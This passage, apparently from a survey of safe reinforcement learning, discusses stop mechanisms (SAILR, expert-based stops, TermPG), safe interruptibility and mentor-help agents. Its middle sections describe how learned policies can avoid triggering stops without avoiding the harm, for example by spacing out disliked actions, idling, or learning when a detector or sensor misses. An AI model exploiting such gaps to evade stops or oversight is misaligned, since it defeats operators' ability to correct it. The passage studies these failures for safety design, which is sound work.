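Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for driving quickly around a circle that was partly outside its permitted area, and its backup policy braked. HalfCheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights, and its backup policy reset the simulation. Both robots broke their limits far less often during training with SAILR than with the established methods the study compared it with. With SAILR, the point robot also earned more reward and was safer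 in deployment, while HalfCheetah's return was similar to its return with the strongest of the other methods.

On HalfCheetah, one version used a simple rule that intervened when the predicted height after the next action was too close to the limit. It broke no limits in training but was consistently unsafe in deployment. Wagener and colleagues think this probably happened because some states had no allowed action, so the policy could reach states where it depended on the reset. Versions that planned several steps ahead intervened earlier and produced policies that stayed safe without the backup.

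This is the closest experimental evidence on what happens when a stop is present in training and missing in deployment. The policies learned online, and the stop responded to danger rather than unfamiliarity, so the result doesn't measure how often MOReL's policies would fail. But it shows that a perfect safety record in training can be due to the stop rather than the policy.

A backup can also be an action the learner can't take itself, such as cutting the power with a kill switch. SAILR's guarantee then also assumes that, wherever the switch would fire, the learner has some action that would have kept it from firing. Designers could also deploy the switch alongside the policy, which would help with failures that didn't occur in training.

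### Stops based on an expert or a passenger

SAILR needs somebody to specify the unsafe states. Ainsworth and colleagues derive stops from the states an expert visits. They estimate h(s), the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in a run, and turn the states with the lowest estimates into stops. With rewards between 0 and 1 and runs of H steps, the best policy that remains falls short of the expert by at most

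H × (the sum of h(s) over the removed states)

If these probabilities add up to 0.01 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, the loss is at most 10 out of a possible 1,000. If the expert never visits the removed states, there is no loss, and the learner may do better than the expert. On a slippery grid, removing the half of the states the expert was least likely to visit barely changed final performance. Ten expert runs were enough to choose the states well.

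Training with stops also kept policies from learning bad habits. Without stops, many HalfCheetah policies learned to flip over and scoot along on their backs. With stops at limits taken from a good policy's states, policies learned to run, but they got no practice at righting themselves.

Ainsworth and colleagues say that any policy trained with these stops can be used in the full environment. They prove that it will collect at least as much reward there, because a stopped run collects nothing more and no reward is negative. Like MOReL's bound, this holds whatever the policy does after it crosses the boundary. They also suggest training the policy further without stops, or gradually enlarging the permitted area. Either would let the policy train beyond the old boundary, though not offline.

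In the work of Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, the stop belongs to the world and remains in place after training. Their example is a passenger who loses patience with a self-driving car. Each uncomfortable action has a hidden cost, and the probability that the passenger ends the ride at a given step is

1 / (1 + e^(b − total cost))

With b = 6, the probability of a stop is 0.2 per cent when the total annoyance is 0, 4.7 per cent when it is 3 and 50 per cent when it is 6. The car's current position is therefore not enough to predict a stop, and the policy also needs the total annoyance as an input.

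Their method, TermPG, estimates the costs from the steps that ended a ride and from those that didn't. It gives the policy a running total of these costs and discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that the ride continues, much as Milosevic and colleagues do after a violation. When its three cost networks differ, it uses the lowest estimate so that the learner tries actions that might turn out to be acceptable, whereas MOReL makes pessimistic assumptions because it can't try actions during training.

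The table shows average rewards over five training runs. In one driving task, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In the other, Tennenholtz and colleagues used a model of people's reactions, built from 512 stops chosen by five people, to determine when to stop. The last two columns cover simple versions of video games with added hidden costs.

| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human stops | Space Invaders | Breakout |
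|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| TermPG, estimated costs also subtracted from reward | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 2.3 |

A fixed penalty worked poorly compared with learning what led to a stop, and in Breakout it did worse than no penalty. But these policies had a terminator in both training and use, so the results don't show how the car would drive with nobody on board to stop it.

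### Avoiding the danger or avoiding the trigger

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned goals, since a policy that lasts longer collects more. That is true when rewards are positive, but a policy can avoid termination without avoiding what the passenger dislikes. In their driving tasks, the passenger forgets anything more than 30 decisions old. With b = 6, suppose the car makes two overtaking manoeuvres with a cost of 1 each. The chance of a stop over 60 decisions is 46 per cent if it makes them together and 33 per cent if it makes them 30 decisions apart. Spacing them out therefore helps a policy that tracks the total cost to avoid termination, but the passenger still experiences both manoeuvres.

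A policy can also avoid stops by doing nothing useful, as Pronovost and colleagues found with spacecraft that stayed away from the ground. Stopping a robot when it leaves the states an expert visited has the same loophole, because the expert always visits the starting position, so the robot can wait there forever. Ainsworth and colleagues propose a separate set of permitted states for each time step, so that a robot still at the start after the expert would have left triggers a stop.

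MOReL's design gives the policy fewer ways to do this. Its detector is a fixed calculation inside the simulator, so no action in a rollout can switch it off, cover its sensors or persuade a supervisor to be lenient. The task reward also discourages idle waiting.

Model exploitation recurs when the detector misses some of the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts high rewards along 100 unfamiliar routes, and the detector flags 99 of them. Training steers the policy away from those 99 and towards the remaining one. The robot then takes the one route whose error the detector missed, even though the detector caught 99 per cent of the errors overall.

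Running the same detector in deployment would not catch this mistake, because the networks whose predictions agreed during training will agree again. A runtime stop is a better check if it relies on something the policy did not train against, such as a sensor that detects the edge of the stairs. It can lose that independence if engineers add deployment records to the log and penalise every recorded stop. The next policy can then learn when the sensor is likely to miss the edge, such as when the robot approaches at an angle.

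Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, take the opposite approach. They want an agent to learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, so that it has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. They show that Q-learning already has this property if the interruptions leave it enough exploration. Its update uses the value of the best next action, even if a supervisor forces the agent to take another one. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, so interruptions affect its estimates unless the designer modifies it.

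For example, suppose one warehouse route is worth 10 and another 8, and a supervisor stops half the trips on the better route before they earn anything. An agent that counts the stopped trips values the better route at 5 and switches to the route worth 8. A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing the route worth 10, even though the supervisor still stops half of its trips.

That would be the wrong behaviour for MOReL's halt, which is meant to change the route the policy takes. But the two ideas suit different kinds of stop. A designer could penalise unfamiliar states in the simulator and leave an operator's emergency button out of all training data. The policy would then learn to avoid those states without learning anything about the button. However, it would also repeat whatever made the operator press the button until somebody changed the reward or the data.

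### Asking for help

Unlike a halt, a call for help supplies an action in the unfamiliar state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return. At any step it may let a mentor act instead. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is also unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The agent would need far too much computation to build.

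More recent work replaces the set of world models with a measure of distance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that starts with no knowledge, never gets a reset and can make mistakes it can't undo. Without help, such an agent has no safe way to begin. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, it can find out which is which only by trying one and risking low reward forever.

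The agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. It takes the action proposed by an ordinary learning algorithm if the mentor took the same action in a similar state. If the nearest state where the mentor took that action is too far away, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it. The proof assumes that copying the mentor's answer from a state at distance d raises the chance of disaster by at most a constant times d. Under this and some standard assumptions about how hard the mentor's policy is to learn, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

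The share of steps with a question can fall very slowly. For states described by n numbers, the bound on this share shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Numbers in the state | Share after a million steps | Share after a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 12 | 59% | 35% |

A Hopper state consists of about a dozen numbers, so under the theorem's bound the agent could still need its mentor's help almost all the time. That bound covers the worst case, and a robot that mostly repeats the same movements should need much less help. MOReL would need a version for agents that start with an offline dataset, which Plaut and colleagues leave to future work.

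When a push sends the warehouse robot into U, it can ask a worker acting as mentor to steer it back, and the logged recovery can be used in the next round of training. But the mentor has to answer before the robot acts. The cart can wait for an answer on a level floor, but the aeroplane needs a fallback controller in the meantime, and the patient needs a safe interim dose.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only follow its existing policy or abstain, when some mistakes are too severe to recover from. The agent abstains when an input seems unfamiliar and learns cautiously where following the policy is worthwhile. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step relative to the best choices tends to zero, though slowly when each input has many dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar,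 the paper proves that no method can achieve this, because there is no safe place to start exploring. The approach also requires that doing nothing be an option, as it is for the cart but not for the aeroplane.
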